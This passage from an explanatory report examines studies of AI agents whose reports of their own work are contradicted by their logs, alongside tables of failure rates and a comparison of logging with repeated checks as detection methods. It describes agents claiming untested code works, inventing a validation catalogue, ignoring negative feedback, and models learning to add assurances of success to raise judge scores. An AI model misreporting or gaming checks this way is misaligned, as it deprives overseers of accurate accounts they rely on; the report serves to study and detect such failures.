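| Completion | 40 | 9 |
| Partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports were among those that claimed completion. If admitting failure were unrelated to accuracy, this would happen only about 1.6% of the time. The pattern may be partly due to reports that admit failure making fewer claims that could be false. An overseer with little time should still start with the reports that claim completion.

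Four of the nine vouched for final code that the builder had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The model may simply have made one more change after testing. Qwen3.6 called its web research agent complete and validated, and said that all citations resolved. One round earlier, a judge model had scored the agent 5 out of 100 on both test cases and reported no matching citations.

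The log shows that Qwen3.6 had received the negative feedback before it wrote its report. It doesn't show whether the model ignored the feedback, lost track of it or meant to mislead. The reason makes little difference to an overseer deciding whether to accept the work, but it matters to a developer, because better record-keeping might help if the model lost track of the feedback and would do little to prevent deception.

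The 9 contradicted reports are 15% of the 61, well below the 37% in Yang and colleagues' random sample, but the two figures use different standards. Wang and colleagues counted a report only if the record contradicted it, not merely because the program later failed on new cases. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced an agent, the delivered agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted.

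### A validation step that never happened

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied agents that carry out a whole research project, from hypothesis to written report. They gave each of 100 tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software. A judge model examined the code, data and logs of all 800 runs for known kinds of failure. The table shows how many runs had each kind at least once.

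| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and left it uncorrected | 82.5% |
| The code differed from the method the agent claimed to use | 72.1% |
| The agent made a claim that no code or log supports | 60.5% |
| A citation didn't support the claim beside it | 19.0% |

Rates of invented evidence varied more between systems. Invented sources or data of untraceable origin appeared in 13 of 100 runs for one system and 61 for another, and invented results appeared in 3 to 36, depending on the system. The judge agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs that both labelled (a kappa of 0.75), but the published figure averages over all 45 kinds of failure, so agreement may be worse for some.

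In one run, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared how far two texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, attributed behaviour to environment or heredity. The agent reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued every relevant passage, 30 in one text and 14 in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent itself had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent also wrote that it had coded both texts in full, although the pages it downloaded contained a notice that the content had been cut off.

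A judge model gave the run full marks on every dimension, but Fei and colleagues point out that it never compared the report with the code. They chose the case as an illustration, so it can't show how often judges make this mistake. But if a developer had used that score as a training reward, the invented check would have received the same reward as a real one.

Yang and colleagues mention two systems in which training did produce something similar. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results of an agent's actions, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant trained in the SALMON project learned to end its answers by rating them helpful or perfect, and did so until the developers added a rule against it.

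In the most common failure in the table, the agent reports the problem, but in the wrong place. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy load with a neural network, and opened its abstract by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In its own review section, it wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". Someone who read only the abstract would not learn this. This is a good reason to put a label beside each claim, although an agent might not fill the labels in. Another agent left the placeholder "To be filled in Stage F." in its review fields.

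### What a log or a repeated check would catch

Software can record an agent's actions as they happen and repeat a check to see whether the result is the same. Each method would catch some of these errors and miss others. The table adds two cases from Fei and colleagues. In one, an agent reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network roughly halved its energy use, but the agent's saved results showed the same energy use before and after. In the other, an agent cited research as evidence about the composition of rock, but that research explains certain seismic readings by temperature.

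| False or unsupported report | Does the log expose it? | Does repeating the check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue of 44 passages | Yes, the step is missing | There is nothing to repeat |
| Tests on a final file that the agent never ran | Yes, the last edit comes after the last test | Only if the final file fails |
| Halved energy use | Yes, if it includes the saved results | Yes |
| "All clean" from filtered output | Yes, to someone who knows the linter | Yes, without the filter |
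| "Deployed and healthy" | Yes, if it gives the version | No, the old version is still healthy |
| "Done", after 225 tests passed | Yes, it shows where the changes went | No, the tests pass again |
| The plugin should start normally | Partly, it shows that the client was a mock | No, the same test passes again |
| Temperature research cited for rock composition | No, someone has to read the source | No |

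Repeating a check catches invented results and copying errors, but a weak check will pass again. The log is more useful for spotting weak checks because it shows which version the agent tested and under what conditions. It can also expose an invented source. One agent cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for a set of company ratings, but its log showed that the agent had never opened the page. DR Tulu's citation reward already penalises references that match nothing the model retrieved.

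A program can make some of these comparisons, such as whether the last test came after the last edit. In Yang and colleagues' first collection, misreported observations and misattributed evidence made up about a fifth of the claims, and a direct comparison with the record would expose many of them. Detecting overstated success usually takes more judgement, because someone has to notice which condition the agent left untested. FaithDetector's results suggest that a model can do much of this work if it has the log.

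Using such a detector as a training reward is riskier because, as Yang and colleagues warn, agents may learn to evade an imperfect one. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, since a model writing its own log could invent entries as easily as it invents checks.

Suppose the model that wrote the bus report adds "(matches the operator's counts)" after the figure of 46,556 trips. A reader could tell from a log of the pages it opened whether it had looked at the counts, and a program could repeat the lookup in seconds. If the model adds "(confirmed by comparison with similar routes)" to the causal claim, a reader could tell from the log which routes it compared, but not whether they were similar enough.
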